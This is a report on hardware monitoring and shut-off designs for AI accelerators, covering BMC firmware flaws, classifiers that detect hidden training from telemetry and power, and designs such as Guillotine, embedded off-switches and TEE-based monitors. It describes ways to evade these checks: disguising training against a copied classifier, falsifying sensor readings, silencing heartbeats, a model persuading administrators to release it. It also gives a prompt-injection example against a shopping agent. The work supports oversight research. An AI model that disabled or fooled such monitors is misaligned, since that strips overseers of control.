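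American Megatrends (AMI) sells BMC firmware called MegaRAC to a range of manufacturers, so a mistake by AMI can affect many brands of server. In August 2022, after a ransomware incident at an AMI partner, the firmware security company Eclypsium learned that AMI's source code was circulating online. Eclypsium started looking for flaws in case criminals were doing the same, and by December it had reported three, according to runZero's *Latest AMI MegaRAC BMC vulnerabilities*.

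A later MegaRAC flaw let an attacker create an administrator account by sending a web request, without a password. According to *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets*, Eclypsium disclosed it in March 2025, when nobody knew of any attacks. On 25 June, CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are exploiting.

Two vulnerabilities from 2026 gave attackers different routes to a server's baseboard management controller (BMC). runZero's *Latest Cisco Integrated Management Controller vulnerabilities* describes a flaw that let a remote attacker change the administrator's password on Cisco's controllers. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* concerns Ironic, a program that sets up physical servers. A user with permission to set up a server through Ironic could send commands to its BMC without exploiting a flaw in the BMC itself.

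In August 2026 Moore, who founded the security company runZero, presented the results of a much larger search. News reports mentioned more than a dozen new flaws, but his slides give a total of 123 confirmed findings, grouped into 35 draft advisories for eight vendors. Most had no fix yet, according to *Out of band, out of mind* (Kerner, 2026). runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* (2026) lists OpenBMC and controllers from Supermicro, HPE, Dell, AMI and Fujitsu among the affected products. Many of the flaws require a login first, as TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* points out, but others can give an attacker that initial access. In September runZero disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC, according to *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), a post on the company's blog.

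According to TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026), Moore also scanned the internet and found more than 86,000 exposed BMCs, 54% of which had at least one critical flaw. A scan of 126,761 BMCs inside corporate networks found that nearly 29% had at least one.

TechSpot reports that up to 75,000 management controllers are still vulnerable to the 2013 password flaw, but Moore's slides give 24,129. The lower figure is more credible. A separate count in The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026) found almost the same number.

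AI servers are among the affected machines. Kerner reports that some of the exposed controllers manage a million dollars' worth of GPUs and have a web login with no password. TechSpot lists an OpenBMC-based system from NVIDIA among the products whose login checks attackers can bypass.

The 1,000 servers in the example fleet are probably identical and run the same firmware, so a critical flaw in one is likely to be in all of them, not in about 290 as the internal rate of 29% might suggest. An attacker with one working method could then silence every monitor at once.

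### AI-assisted bug finding and slow patches

Moore's team relied heavily on AI. It collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, converted the machine code into a readable form, and had several language models examine the same files. Agreement between models helped filter out false leads. The team then tested promising findings in emulators and on nine physical servers. The work used 38 billion tokens (the units of text that a model processes) in one month, and 396 experiments failed.

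In 2026 Google and Anthropic also used AI to independently find an 18-year-old flaw in EDK II, the open-source code from which most manufacturers build the firmware that starts a computer (The Hacker News, *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw*, 2026). Google's firmware team found it in May with a review system built on its Gemini models. Anthropic found it in early September with an unreleased model, which worked from the code alone and also wrote a fix and tests.

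The error dates from April 2008 and affects the code that starts a machine over a network, which companies use to set up servers in bulk. An attacker who can reach a server during that short period can always crash it. To run code on the server, the attacker must also know its exact firmware version. In Google's laboratory test, the server started an unsigned operating system even though Secure Boot was still on.

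The flaw weakens attestation of the host, because an attacker can run code inside firmware that has already passed its measurement. That code could record the hash of the approved operating system but start a different one. The flaw doesn't directly break a monitor on a separate controller, because it is in the host's firmware.

Fail-closed monitoring could make an attack easier to time. If the fleet boots over the network, an attacker can silence a monitor to cause a reset and be ready when the server restarts.

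Nobody had been responsible for the faulty part of EDK II since mid-2023. The project's maintainers published an advisory on the flaw on 22 October, rating its severity 9.5 out of 10. On 1 December, 40 days later, manufacturers were still releasing updates with the fix, one server model at a time. Anthropic warns in *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) that the fix could take months to reach machines in use.

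Researchers usually keep a flaw secret while manufacturers prepare a fix. Secrecy protects less when several groups have models that can find the same flaw, as happened here within about four months. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's wait before publishing serious flaws from 90 days to 30. If a server maker takes 120 days to deliver new firmware, a flaw reported under this policy could be public for 90 days before an operator can remove it.

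Keeping up with bugs is also hard for well-maintained software. A ProPublica article on Techdirt's *bug patching* page reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found 90 critical bugs in Microsoft SharePoint in April 2026 alone. A Microsoft manager said engineers were in "a mad dash" to keep up. BMC firmware often gets much less attention, and many operators hesitate to update it because a failed update can disable a server.

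AI can help defenders as much as attackers if someone writes a fix and it gets installed. Otherwise, every improvement in bug finding favours the attacker. An operator who judged a controller secure in 2024 can't rely on that judgment now, even if the controller hasn't changed.

Frequent updates also complicate heartbeat monitoring. If the operator updates every controller once a month, about 33 restart each day, and each sends no heartbeats for a while before starting a new session. The verifier needs a list of expected silences. After each update, it must also reject the old firmware's measurement, or an attacker could reinstall the flawed version and still pass verification.

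### What defenders can change

The simplest defence is to limit access to the BMC. Moore recommends turning off IPMI where possible, disabling the host's local channel to the BMC, and giving every BMC a unique username and password. Each BMC should also have its own network port and, where practical, its own isolated network segment, so that a compromised BMC can't be used to attack another.

But network separation fails easily. On many servers the BMC shares a network port with the host. Kerner explains that such a BMC can lose its settings and automatically obtain an address on whatever network the port is connected to. Even a separate network doesn't close the local channel between the host and the BMC.

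**A second chip can check the BMC.** It measures the BMC's firmware before the BMC runs, and a stricter version keeps the BMC off until it has verified the firmware's signature. This would have exposed iLOBleed, which relied on administrators reading the firmware's version number from the infected controller itself.

But the second chip has to check more than the firmware. On one vendor's controllers, Moore found that an attacker could hide a program in a configuration backup. The program survived resets without changing the firmware, so a hash of the firmware would still match.

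Reducing the amount of code is a more thorough defence. A typical BMC runs a full operating system, a web server and remote video, and a flaw in any of them may expose the monitor's signing key. CIDER's watchdog program has only 200 lines and uses a cryptographic library mathematically proved to match its specification. The specification can still omit something, though, and the proof doesn't cover faults in the chip.

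An operator could therefore put the signing key and the heartbeat program on a small chip with verified code, and use the BMC only to carry messages and read sensors. An intruder on the BMC could still block heartbeats or falsify sensor readings, but couldn't sign a heartbeat. This makes the monitor harder to impersonate but doesn't give it better information about the workload.

### Detecting training from telemetry

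Even an uncompromised controller needs data about the AI workload that an intruder on the host can't falsify. Reading accelerator memory would run into the semantic gap, so researchers have tried to answer the narrower question of whether an accelerator is training a model or only running one.

Training a model and running it both include a forward pass, in which the model turns data into an output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, and an optimizer update, which makes the adjustments. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes roughly three times as much computation as running the model on it.

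*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that NVIDIA's management software, NVML, provides for every recent GPU. The readings include power, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and data traffic to and from the host. Rahman and Tajdari took each reading once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. The runs covered training, ordinary model use (inference), and other work such as video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

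The classifier is a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that vote. It separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy over 30-second periods. It was also at least 99.8% accurate on each of nine GPU models that were not in its training data.

The researchers then spent five rounds disguising training by slowing it down, reducing its memory use or mixing it with inference, and retraining the classifier on the new disguises. To estimate how well it would handle an unfamiliar disguise, they left one family of disguises at a time out of the training data and tested on that family. Average accuracy was 95.2%, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several GPUs together.

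In the last round, the evader had a copy of the classifier. One method ran this copy alongside the hidden training, continued training only while the copy's estimated probability of training was below 30%, and otherwise switched to harmless work. Methods of this kind evaded the previous round's classifier up to 94% of the time. After retraining on other attacks from the same round, the classifier caught 43% to 87% of the attacks it hadn't been trained on.

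Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy use favours the defender, because nobody can train without the backward pass. Training does use more energy than inference on the same amount of text, but a monitor doesn't know how much text the accelerator processed, so an operator could claim that the extra energy went on more inference. Because total energy alone can't distinguish the two, the classifier depends on patterns over time, which an evader can try to change.

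The classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of the periods without training. If all 8,000 accelerators in the example fleet were running inference, it would wrongly flag about 245 of them at any moment. Raising the threshold would reduce these false alarms but let more hidden training through. A verifier could use the classifier to choose which servers to inspect, but cutting power on the basis of one result would be reckless.

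All of these figures hold only if the readings are genuine. A cloud company watching its customers can often assume they are, because it controls the host. But an intruder who controls the host could make NVML return readings from an earlier, innocent job. Rahman and Tajdari therefore call for a protected way to read the counters, signed readings with nonces, and attestation of the monitoring program. The accuracy figures also depend on all nine readings, so they don't apply to a BMC that receives only power and temperature.

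### Detecting training from power

A sensor on the power cable does not rely on the host's software. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 NVL. The probe detects the magnetic field that the current produces. They recorded 930 five-second samples, at 10 million readings a second, from 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work.

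The classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models not in its training data. The optimizer update was the easiest part of training to recognise. It mostly moves data through memory rather than calculating, so power drops briefly.

Most of the useful signal was below 20,000 cycles a second. Accuracy barely fell when the researchers kept only one reading in 256, or about 39,000 readings a second. At that rate and two bytes per reading, all 8,000 accelerators in the example fleet would still produce about 54 terabytes a day. The controllers would therefore have to classify the signal locally and put only the result in their heartbeats.

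Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways to disguise training in another 680 recordings. One uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The table gives the share of disguised training that the detector caught.

| Disguise | Detector trained only on undisguised work | Detector also trained on the other three disguises |
|---|---|---|
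| Splitting the optimizer update into pieces | 100% | 100% |
| Slowing the training down | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixing training with decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Mixing LoRA with decoy inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| The same LoRA disguise, with an extra rule for brief power drops | 90–100% | 98–100% |

The researchers designed the extra rule to catch this particular disguise, and an operator who knew the rule might evade it by filling the power drop with other work. The disguises also reduced training speed by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary full training.

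The probe measures what the accelerator actually draws, so an evader has to change the computation, not just a number in software. But somebody must install the probe and protect it from tampering. This one fitted around the cable of a plug-in card. Accelerators in eight-GPU servers usually draw power through a shared board, so the manufacturer would have to build in a sensor for each one. The experiment used a single GPU, and Gargiulo and Kulp haven't yet established that the method works on other devices.

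### Timing the accelerator's answers

A verifier with no trusted hardware at the server can still set the accelerator a task and time the answer. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, designed four kinds of task for cases in which both the host and the GPU may be dishonest:

- a search that keeps many processing units busy at once
- a chain of calculations in which each step needs the previous result
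- large matrix multiplications, which use the same circuits as AI models
- a test of whether data is in the GPU's own fast memory

In the matrix test, the verifier sends a nonce, and the GPU derives two matrices from it, multiplies them and returns a hash of the result. The verifier checks the hash and how long the GPU took to respond. If the task takes 1.5 seconds on a free GPU and 3 seconds on a busy one, a 2-second limit on the average response time would expose a GPU that is usually busy with other work.

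The result shows how much of the GPU was available, not what else it was doing. A slow answer could result from hidden training, permitted inference or a poor connection. An operator might also keep a spare accelerator to answer the tasks, unless the verifier tests every accelerator at the same time. Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as indicators rather than proofs.

Testing also uses computing time. A one-second task every minute would take 1.7% of the example fleet's capacity, or about 133 accelerators. The method seems better suited to confirming that chips are idle, as an agreement between states might require, than to monitoring a busy data centre.

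### The stacked controller of November 2026

A controller attached directly to the accelerator chip could have its own connections to the chip's sensors. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (Benda, Kurshan and Franzon, 2026) proposes a security chip that sits on top of an AI chip or connects to it through a shared base layer. The security chip would continuously monitor activity counters and temperature sensors and learn to recognise unusual behaviour. It is intended for small devices such as cameras and drones, but the idea would suit a data-centre accelerator equally well.

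They tested the idea on an NVIDIA L40S graphics card with six workloads, and took readings ten times a second for five minutes.

| Workload | Average power |
|---|---|
| Idle | 44.6 W |
| Simulated training | 348.9 W |
| Simulated inference | Below 90 W |
| Imitation cryptocurrency mining | 87.2 W |
| Simulated theft of data from the card's memory | 33.6 W |
| RowHammer, an attack that disturbs memory by reading it repeatedly | 237 W |

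No single reading separated all six, but combinations of readings did. For example, the simulated theft used less power than an idle card while moving far more data. Benda and colleagues conclude that the method can classify such behaviour accurately, but they support this with plots of the groups and don't report an error rate. The training workload was a repeated matrix multiplication rather than the training of a model.

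Their own inference workload ran at a high clock speed with no reported processor use, which contradicts their claim that no legitimate workload shows this pattern. Only the amount of data traffic clearly separated that workload from the imitation mining.

The experiment did not include a stacked chip. It took its readings through NVML with an ordinary user's rights on the host, and an intruder on the host could falsify readings taken this way. The results support the claim that these workloads look different when the readings have not been falsified, as Rahman and Tajdari had already found with many more workloads. The results provide no evidence that the stacked chip would get accurate readings from a compromised machine, or that it would catch a workload designed to look normal.

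A suitable test would let an intruder with full control of the host falsify every value NVML returns. Researchers could then compare the stacked chip's readings with those of an independent power probe. Benda and colleagues have so far only proposed the stacked chip, so the test cannot be run until one is built.

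## Designs that let an isolated monitor stop an AI accelerator, 2024 to 2026

A monitor with accurate readings still needs a way to act on them. A BMC can cut a server's power, but attackers have been breaking into BMCs for more than a decade. Researchers have therefore proposed hardware that gives a monitor direct control over the accelerator, or over what an AI model can do with it. Other designs put the monitor in a TEE, or try to avoid relying on any chip that both sides must trust. Few of these designs have been built.

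| Design | Where the monitor sits | What it observes | How it shows it is running | What happens if it falls silent | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guillotine | On processor cores of its own | The model's memory and everything that enters or leaves | Heartbeats to and from a control console | Power and network cables disconnect | A design |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | On a processor sealed in with the accelerator | Data going into and out of the accelerator | A regular "all OK" signal | Staff investigate, or the accelerator's licence runs out | A prototype that measures power |
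| Embedded off-switches | In thousands of small circuits on the accelerator | Nothing about the workload | Requests for new licences | The accelerator stops once it has used up its allowance | A design |
| Omega | In a TEE, alongside the AI agents | Agents' messages to tools and to each other | A signed report with each result | The agents lose access to their tools | A prototype without some of its isolation |
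| Proof-of-Guardrail | In a TEE, around one agent | The agent's inputs and responses | A signed proof for a response | The user gets no proof | A working prototype |
| Low-trust verification | On network taps and separate checking machines | Network traffic | Signed hashes of the traffic | The other side notices, but nothing stops | A draft design |

### Guillotine: a model on its own cores

A hypervisor is software that runs other programs and controls what they can access. It normally shares processor cores with those programs, and traces in shared caches can sometimes reveal its activity to them. Mickens and colleagues keep Guillotine's hypervisor on separate cores from the AI model to prevent this.

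A hypervisor core can pause a model core, read and change its registers, step through its program one instruction at a time, or power it down. It can also prevent the model from adding executable code to its own memory. Access to the registers would remove the blind spot that the 2014 address-translation attack exploited.

The model cores have no direct connection to the GPUs, the network or storage. To use a device, the model writes a request into shared memory and signals a hypervisor core. The hypervisor checks the request, passes it to the device if it is acceptable, and writes the result back. A limit on the rate of signals keeps the model from overwhelming the hypervisor. GPUs do most of a model's computation, so a great many requests would take this route. Mickens and colleagues have not measured the delay this adds.

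The system has six isolation levels:

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Standard | The model uses its devices under supervision |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts inputs or outputs, or records more of them |
| Severed | The model loses all devices, but its cores stay on so that the hypervisor can examine them |
| Offline | All cores power down, and switches disconnect the cables |
| Decapitation | The switches damage the cables, so staff must replace them before a restart |
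| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the hardware |

Seven administrators share control of the system. Any three can move it to a stricter level, but relaxing it takes five. A model that had persuaded four administrators could not get itself released, and the other three could still shut it down. If it persuaded five, it could get itself released, and the other two would be too few to tighten the level again. Mickens and colleagues set no higher threshold for the last level, which destroys the data centre, so three corrupt or deceived administrators could vote to do that.

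The hypervisor cores and the administrators' control console send each other heartbeats, and the system goes offline if either side fails to receive one. Mickens and colleagues give no heartbeat interval or timeout, and they do not say that the heartbeats are signed or tied to an attestation. The console checks an attestation of the hardware and the hypervisor before it loads a model, but an intruder who took over the hypervisor later could keep sending unsigned heartbeats.

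Read literally, the rule would cause a shutdown whenever a single heartbeat was missed. Guillotine's console is connected to the hypervisor cores by dedicated wires, which should lose far fewer messages than an ordinary network, but a practical version would still need a stated timeout. It would also need a clearer account of what happens when the console fails. The hypervisor cores can power down the model cores, but the design relies on the console to coordinate the switches that disconnect the cables.

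Guillotine needs new processors, so it cannot run on existing servers. Mickens and colleagues suggest that governments require it for the riskiest models and reduce the legal liability of companies that use it.

### A processor sealed in with the accelerator

Petrie and Aarne propose sealing a guarantee processor in with the accelerator. This processor can either issue signed statements about the accelerator's work or block work that breaks a rule.

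In the strongest version, the guarantee processor is part of an interlock, a component that all data and instructions must pass through to enter or leave the accelerator. The verifier therefore does not have to trust the accelerator's reports. The interlock can also control how many accelerators work together by encrypting outgoing data so that only approved ones can read it.

An interlock closer to the chip sees more of the computation but has to handle far more data. Petrie and Aarne made a rough estimate of the computation needed to encrypt all the traffic on each connection of an NVIDIA H100, expressed as a share of what the chip can do:

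| Connection | Data per second | Share of the chip's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| The accelerator's own memory | 3,000 GB | 11% |
| Links to nearby accelerators | 900 GB | 3% |
| The link towards the wider network | 128 GB | 0.5% |

Dedicated encryption circuits would probably reduce this overhead. The estimate still helps explain why Petrie and Aarne favour the last connection for a first version. At that connection, a modified network card could serve as the interlock. Modern network cards already contain processors and encryption hardware, and operators can replace the cards without redesigning the accelerator. Amazon uses its own cards to isolate customers from each other.

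But a network card can monitor only traffic that leaves the server or rack. A job that fits on a few neighbouring accelerators can pass its intermediate results over the links between them, bypassing the card.

Interlocks could, for example, enforce a limit on the total computation that goes into one model. Each interlock keeps a list of the accelerators that have contributed to its data and the number of operations each has performed. It sends the list along with any data. The receiving interlock adds new entries to its own list and, where both lists include the same accelerator, keeps the higher number.

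Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each kept only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add its own 2,000 again and get 5,000. If A instead keeps a separate entry for each accelerator, it records 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A list for a million accelerators would take about 30 MB.

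An operator could try to evade the limit by saving a half-trained model, restarting the accelerators and loading the model as if it were new data. Petrie and Aarne would require an auditor to approve large amounts of outside data, or make the operator wait before using it. If a run had to stop at 10²⁶ operations and each restart required a three-month wait, the waits alone would add up to more than two years before training reached 10²⁷.

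### Licences, clocks and tampering

Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that someone can investigate any accelerator that misses one. Missing a signal doesn't stop the accelerator, so they also add a licence that expires. The guarantee processor blocks the accelerator if it has run too long without a new licence, or if the licence requires newer firmware than the processor has installed.

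The guarantee processor needs either a protected clock or a counter of the accelerator's cycles to measure how long the accelerator has run. A cycle counter is simpler, but it stops while the chip is idle. An operator with a 90-day licence could therefore leave an accelerator switched off for a year and then use it for 90 days under year-old rules. Petrie and Aarne suggest usage reports to catch this kind of hoarding.

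The length of the licence also determines how quickly the authorities can act, since an operator with a three-month licence can ignore a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences mean more work for operators, especially those that keep their machines offline. One-way data links could deliver licences to such machines without letting any data out.

The protection fails if the operator can open the enclosure and disconnect the guarantee processor. Conductive mesh in the walls and sensors for radiation, lasers or sudden temperature changes can detect tampering, and a battery keeps them running when the main power is off. The system could respond by wiping its signing keys, or it could destroy the accelerator by sending a surge through it from charged capacitors, permanently changing thousands of tiny fuses on the chip, or using a material that burns through it.

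Small security devices have used such enclosures for decades, but an accelerator is harder to enclose because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat, and air or liquid has to pass through the walls to cool it. Accelerators also break down. Petrie and Aarne cite a training run on 16,000 GPUs that had 466 interruptions in 54 days, mostly because of hardware. At that rate, the 8,000 accelerators in the example fleet would have about four interruptions a day. Letting staff open an enclosure for repairs would give a cheat an excuse to open it, but sealing it permanently would mean losing some accelerators that could have been repaired. Putting spare accelerators inside each enclosure would help but would add to the cost.

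Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat today's best enclosures, but they can't say how much it would cost per accelerator. Seals and cameras may be enough against secret cheating, because an operator would have to defeat them on a large share of its machines.

The existing prototype measures an accelerator's power use but is far from being an interlock. Petrie and Aarne estimated in April 2025 that a programme costing $10 million to $100 million could produce a deployable system in two to four years if the system fitted easily into existing hardware. If manufacturers had to build it into their chips, replacing older accelerators in leading AI work would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. They had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027.

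### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

If a design relies on a single guarantee processor, an attacker has to defeat only that component. In 2024 James Petrie proposed a licence check in the accelerator's firmware, which would be quick to deploy but could be defeated by one well-aimed physical attack. For instance, an attacker might disturb the chip's voltage just as it checks a signature, so that it accepts unauthorised firmware.

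Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, instead spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each controls some simple function that the chip can't do without, such as sending data left or right according to the first digit of its address. Each block works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and its function doesn't work.
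2. The block generates a random nonce and sends it, through the chip's owner, to the authority that issues licences.
3. The authority signs a licence for that nonce.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key wired permanently into the chip. If the signature is valid, it increases the allowance.
5. Every operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the function stops.

This design is close to an authenticated watchdog timer, except that the block stops part of the chip instead of resetting a device, and it counts operations instead of seconds, so it needs no clock. Because it counts operations, withholding a licence limits how much more the chip can compute, not how long it can run. An allowance meant for one day at full speed lasts two days at half speed.

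An attacker would have to disable most of the security blocks without damaging the functions they control. Petrie would place the blocks right beside the chip's working circuits, so that a slip with an editing tool ruins the chip. The circuits on an advanced accelerator are also too small for the most common editing tools to modify accurately. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 blocks would use 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100.

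Having many blocks doesn't protect against a weakness they all share. A stolen licensing key or a flaw in the signature method would unlock every block at once. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several kinds of block, including some that don't use cryptography. One of these would store 10,000 secret bits that the authority also knows, and each licence would have to reveal 50 bits of the block's choosing. After about 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half the secret and would have to guess around 25 bits of the next answer. That would take roughly 2²⁵ (34 million) attempts, or about a year if the block accepts one attempt a second.

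The blocks can switch an accelerator off, but they don't observe its workload. In the example fleet, the verifier could add monitoring by tying licences to heartbeats, as it could with watchdog tickets. With 1,000 blocks on each of 8,000 accelerators and two licences a day for each block, it would have to sign 16 million licences a day, or 185 a second. To limit an unmonitored accelerator to about ten minutes of work, it would have to sign more than 13,000 a second. Petrie has in mind licences that last for days, which would leave time to repair a broken network connection. Such licences are better suited to controlling stolen or smuggled chips, his main concern, than to stopping an AI agent that has just silenced its monitor.

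Nobody has built such a chip. Manufacturers would have to add the blocks at the design stage, and a mistake in them could disable chips whose owners have done nothing wrong.

### Monitors inside TEEs

One advantage of trusted execution environments (TEEs) is that operators can already buy them. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out that technology companies are using them to sell private AI services. A customer's device checks an attestation to confirm which software will process its data before sending any, and an auditor could perform much the same check. Companies would then have a commercial reason to build most of what regulators need.

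*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, which runs AI agents in a confidential virtual machine, a TEE that holds a whole operating system. The virtual machine has a protected connection to an H100. The agents have no direct access to the network. When an agent tries to use an outside tool or contact another agent, Omega checks the request against a written policy and forwards or rejects it.

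For example, a web page might contain hidden text telling a shopping agent that guitars must always be bought in pairs. If the policy allows only one purchase, Omega blocks the second regardless of the agent's reasoning.

Bodea and colleagues tested five kinds of attack. Without the policies, 90% to 100% of the attempts succeeded. With them, none did, although one kind required the user to confirm the action. The researchers had written the policies with these attacks in mind, so the test shows that Omega enforces its rules but doesn't show whether an operator would think of the right ones. Even with the policies on, the attacks reduced how often the best of three models made the correct tool call, from 99% to 81%. Without the policies, the rate under attack was 71%.

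Each step of an agent's work took 7% longer on average than in an ordinary virtual machine and 36% longer than in a container, a lighter way of separating programs. The policy check itself took about 40 milliseconds, less than 2.5% of the time it takes to serve a model request. But the prototype lacks the hardware privilege levels that are supposed to protect Omega from its own agents. Bodea and colleagues estimate that these would add at most 0.03% to the running time. Without them, nobody can test whether an agent could break out and disable the policy check.

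Omega attests to the platform at the start of a session and signs a report with each result, but it sends no heartbeats. It doesn't try to stop an operator from shutting it down. This matters less than it would for a separate monitor, because agents that reach their tools only through Omega can't use them once it stops. But the operator could start another copy of the same agents outside Omega, and only people who insist on seeing a report would notice.

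*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a narrower problem, which is that an agent's developer may advertise a guardrail without running it. A guardrail is a program that checks what goes into and comes out of the agent. In the paper's system, the developer loads a public guardrail into a TEE, which measures it, and then adds the private agent. When a user asks for proof, the TEE signs the guardrail's measurement together with a hash of the user's message and the response. This lets the user check, without learning how the agent works, that this guardrail handled this response.

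In tests, the user's check caught every altered guardrail, response and proof. Running the agent and its guardrail in the TEE took 25% to 38% longer, and each proof added about a tenth of a second. The rented machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one, mainly because the TEE has to keep all its software in memory.

A valid proof is weak evidence that the response is safe. The content filter that Jin and colleagues used caught 54% of the unsafe material in their test set, and 41% of what it flagged was harmless. A dishonest developer can also experiment on a private copy of the guardrail until something gets past it. Because the TEE does not measure the agent, the agent might exploit a bug in the measured program and skip the guardrail. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the system as proof of safety.

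### Physical attacks on protected memory

A TEE on a server's main processor encrypts data before sending it to the separate memory chips. In autumn 2025, several academic teams showed that a person with access to the machine could exploit this by placing an inexpensive circuit board between the processor and its memory to record or redirect the encrypted traffic.

The attacks worked because the processors always encrypted the same value at the same address in the same way, so an observer could tell when a value repeated. In some cases, an observer could also put back old encrypted data without the processor detecting it. Some researchers recovered the keys that sign attestations. An operator with one of those keys could produce a valid attestation for a monitor that isn't running.

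Intel and AMD replied that they do not claim their products resist this kind of physical attack. This matches what users of the technology assume. Bodea and colleagues exclude physical attacks from the threats Omega is meant to resist, and Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that NVIDIA made no claim that its protected GPUs could withstand sophisticated tampering. The encryption method is part of the processor, so a software update can't replace it. A full fix would need hardware that encrypts every write differently and checks that memory returns the latest version of the data, which takes extra memory and time.

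The attacks require inserting a circuit board, which the server's owner can do in private. Malware can't do this, and an AI agent would need a person to do it. A TEE is therefore a reasonable place to run a monitor that protects a company from intruders, but a weak one for a monitor that has to report on the company itself, unless someone guards the machine.

Gloria Z thinks the largest problem is that outsiders have no good way to confirm that a chip matches its published design. Even a TEE with perfect encryption would not solve this.

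### Checking without a shared chip

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya argues that rival states don't have to agree on a chip they both trust, which they may never do. In his design, each side relies only on digital hardware that it made itself, because commercial manufacturers are unlikely to convince anyone that they can keep out foreign governments, let alone their own.

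In this design, the state that owns the data centre is the prover, and the state that wants evidence is the verifier. The process has four steps:

1. Simple devices called network taps copy the traffic between the prover's AI servers and compute hashes of it.
2. The verifier receives the signed hashes, which don't reveal the traffic. The prover keeps the traffic itself.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the prover has to produce the matching records.
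4. The records go into a sealed room with no outside connection. Machines there repeat the computation and release only an answer that both sides agreed on beforehand, such as whether an approved model produced the output.

The prover can't change a record later, because the record would no longer match its hash. Each side also checks the other's devices by having separate processors compute the same results. If the verifier's tap sent out secrets in place of a hash, the prover would find that the output differed from its own calculation.

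Random checks can catch a prover that breaks the rules repeatedly, even if the verifier checks only a small share of workloads. The chance of detection grows with each violation, as it did for intruders who repeatedly altered memory under Copilot's scans. If the verifier checks one workload in 10,000, a prover that breaks the rules 10,000 times has a 63% chance of having at least one violation checked. After 50,000 violations, the chance is 99.3%. This only works if the taps cover every connection, because the sample can't include work done on a hidden server or sent over an unrecorded cable.

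Physical security has to fill that gap. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of the data centre's outer perimeter, the taps' cables, everyone who enters and the equipment they touch. Sensors check for radio or sound signals that might carry data out, and inspectors examine randomly chosen components. He wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to be ready within weeks or months. He hasn't yet shown that a full system would meet these targets.

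Cankaya's main technical disagreement with Petrie and Aarne is over how much the verifier needs to know. Their operation count could support a limit on the size of training runs. Cankaya thinks such totals are too coarse for rules about which models a country may use and for what purpose, so he wants evidence that identifies every run of a model. More detailed evidence can support more kinds of rule, but it requires storing far more confidential data and being able to repeat any computation on demand.

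If a tap stops sending hashes, the verifier knows that something is wrong, but the accelerators keep running. Detection may be enough between states, since a government that values an agreement has reasons not to get caught breaking it, but it wouldn't stop an AI agent that had just disabled its monitor. A failed check also doesn't show whether the cause was cheating or a memory error, so Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate. For states that don't trust monitoring of the chips, *The Closing Window* mentions the simpler fallback of giving each other full access to information about their workloads, though few governments or companies would welcome that.

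### Who holds the keys

The strongest objection to a built-in shut-off is that it works for anyone who controls it. A thief who obtains its keys could disable thousands of accelerators or unlock stolen ones. A government that holds the keys could threaten chip owners in other countries.

In August 2025, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or back doors, because hackers and hostile states could exploit a permanent control outside the owner's hands. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to answer questions about alleged back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market. NVIDIA has an obvious commercial interest in the argument, but the security point doesn't depend on its motives, since attackers have targeted BMCs, which can switch off a server.

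In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that a worldwide system for controlling AI chips could lead to serious abuse, and they offer several safeguards. The design would be public, so that anyone could look for back doors. The mechanism that destroys a chip after tampering would be separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody could trigger it remotely. A country could also use the system only to verify claims, without letting it block anything, which would give governments no new power to coerce. If the system did enforce rules, several major states would have to approve each one.

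The first two safeguards are sound but don't cover the ordinary way of stopping a chip. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor block any accelerator that hasn't installed an update for, say, three months, so anyone who can withhold the update can stop the chip without using the tamper mechanism.

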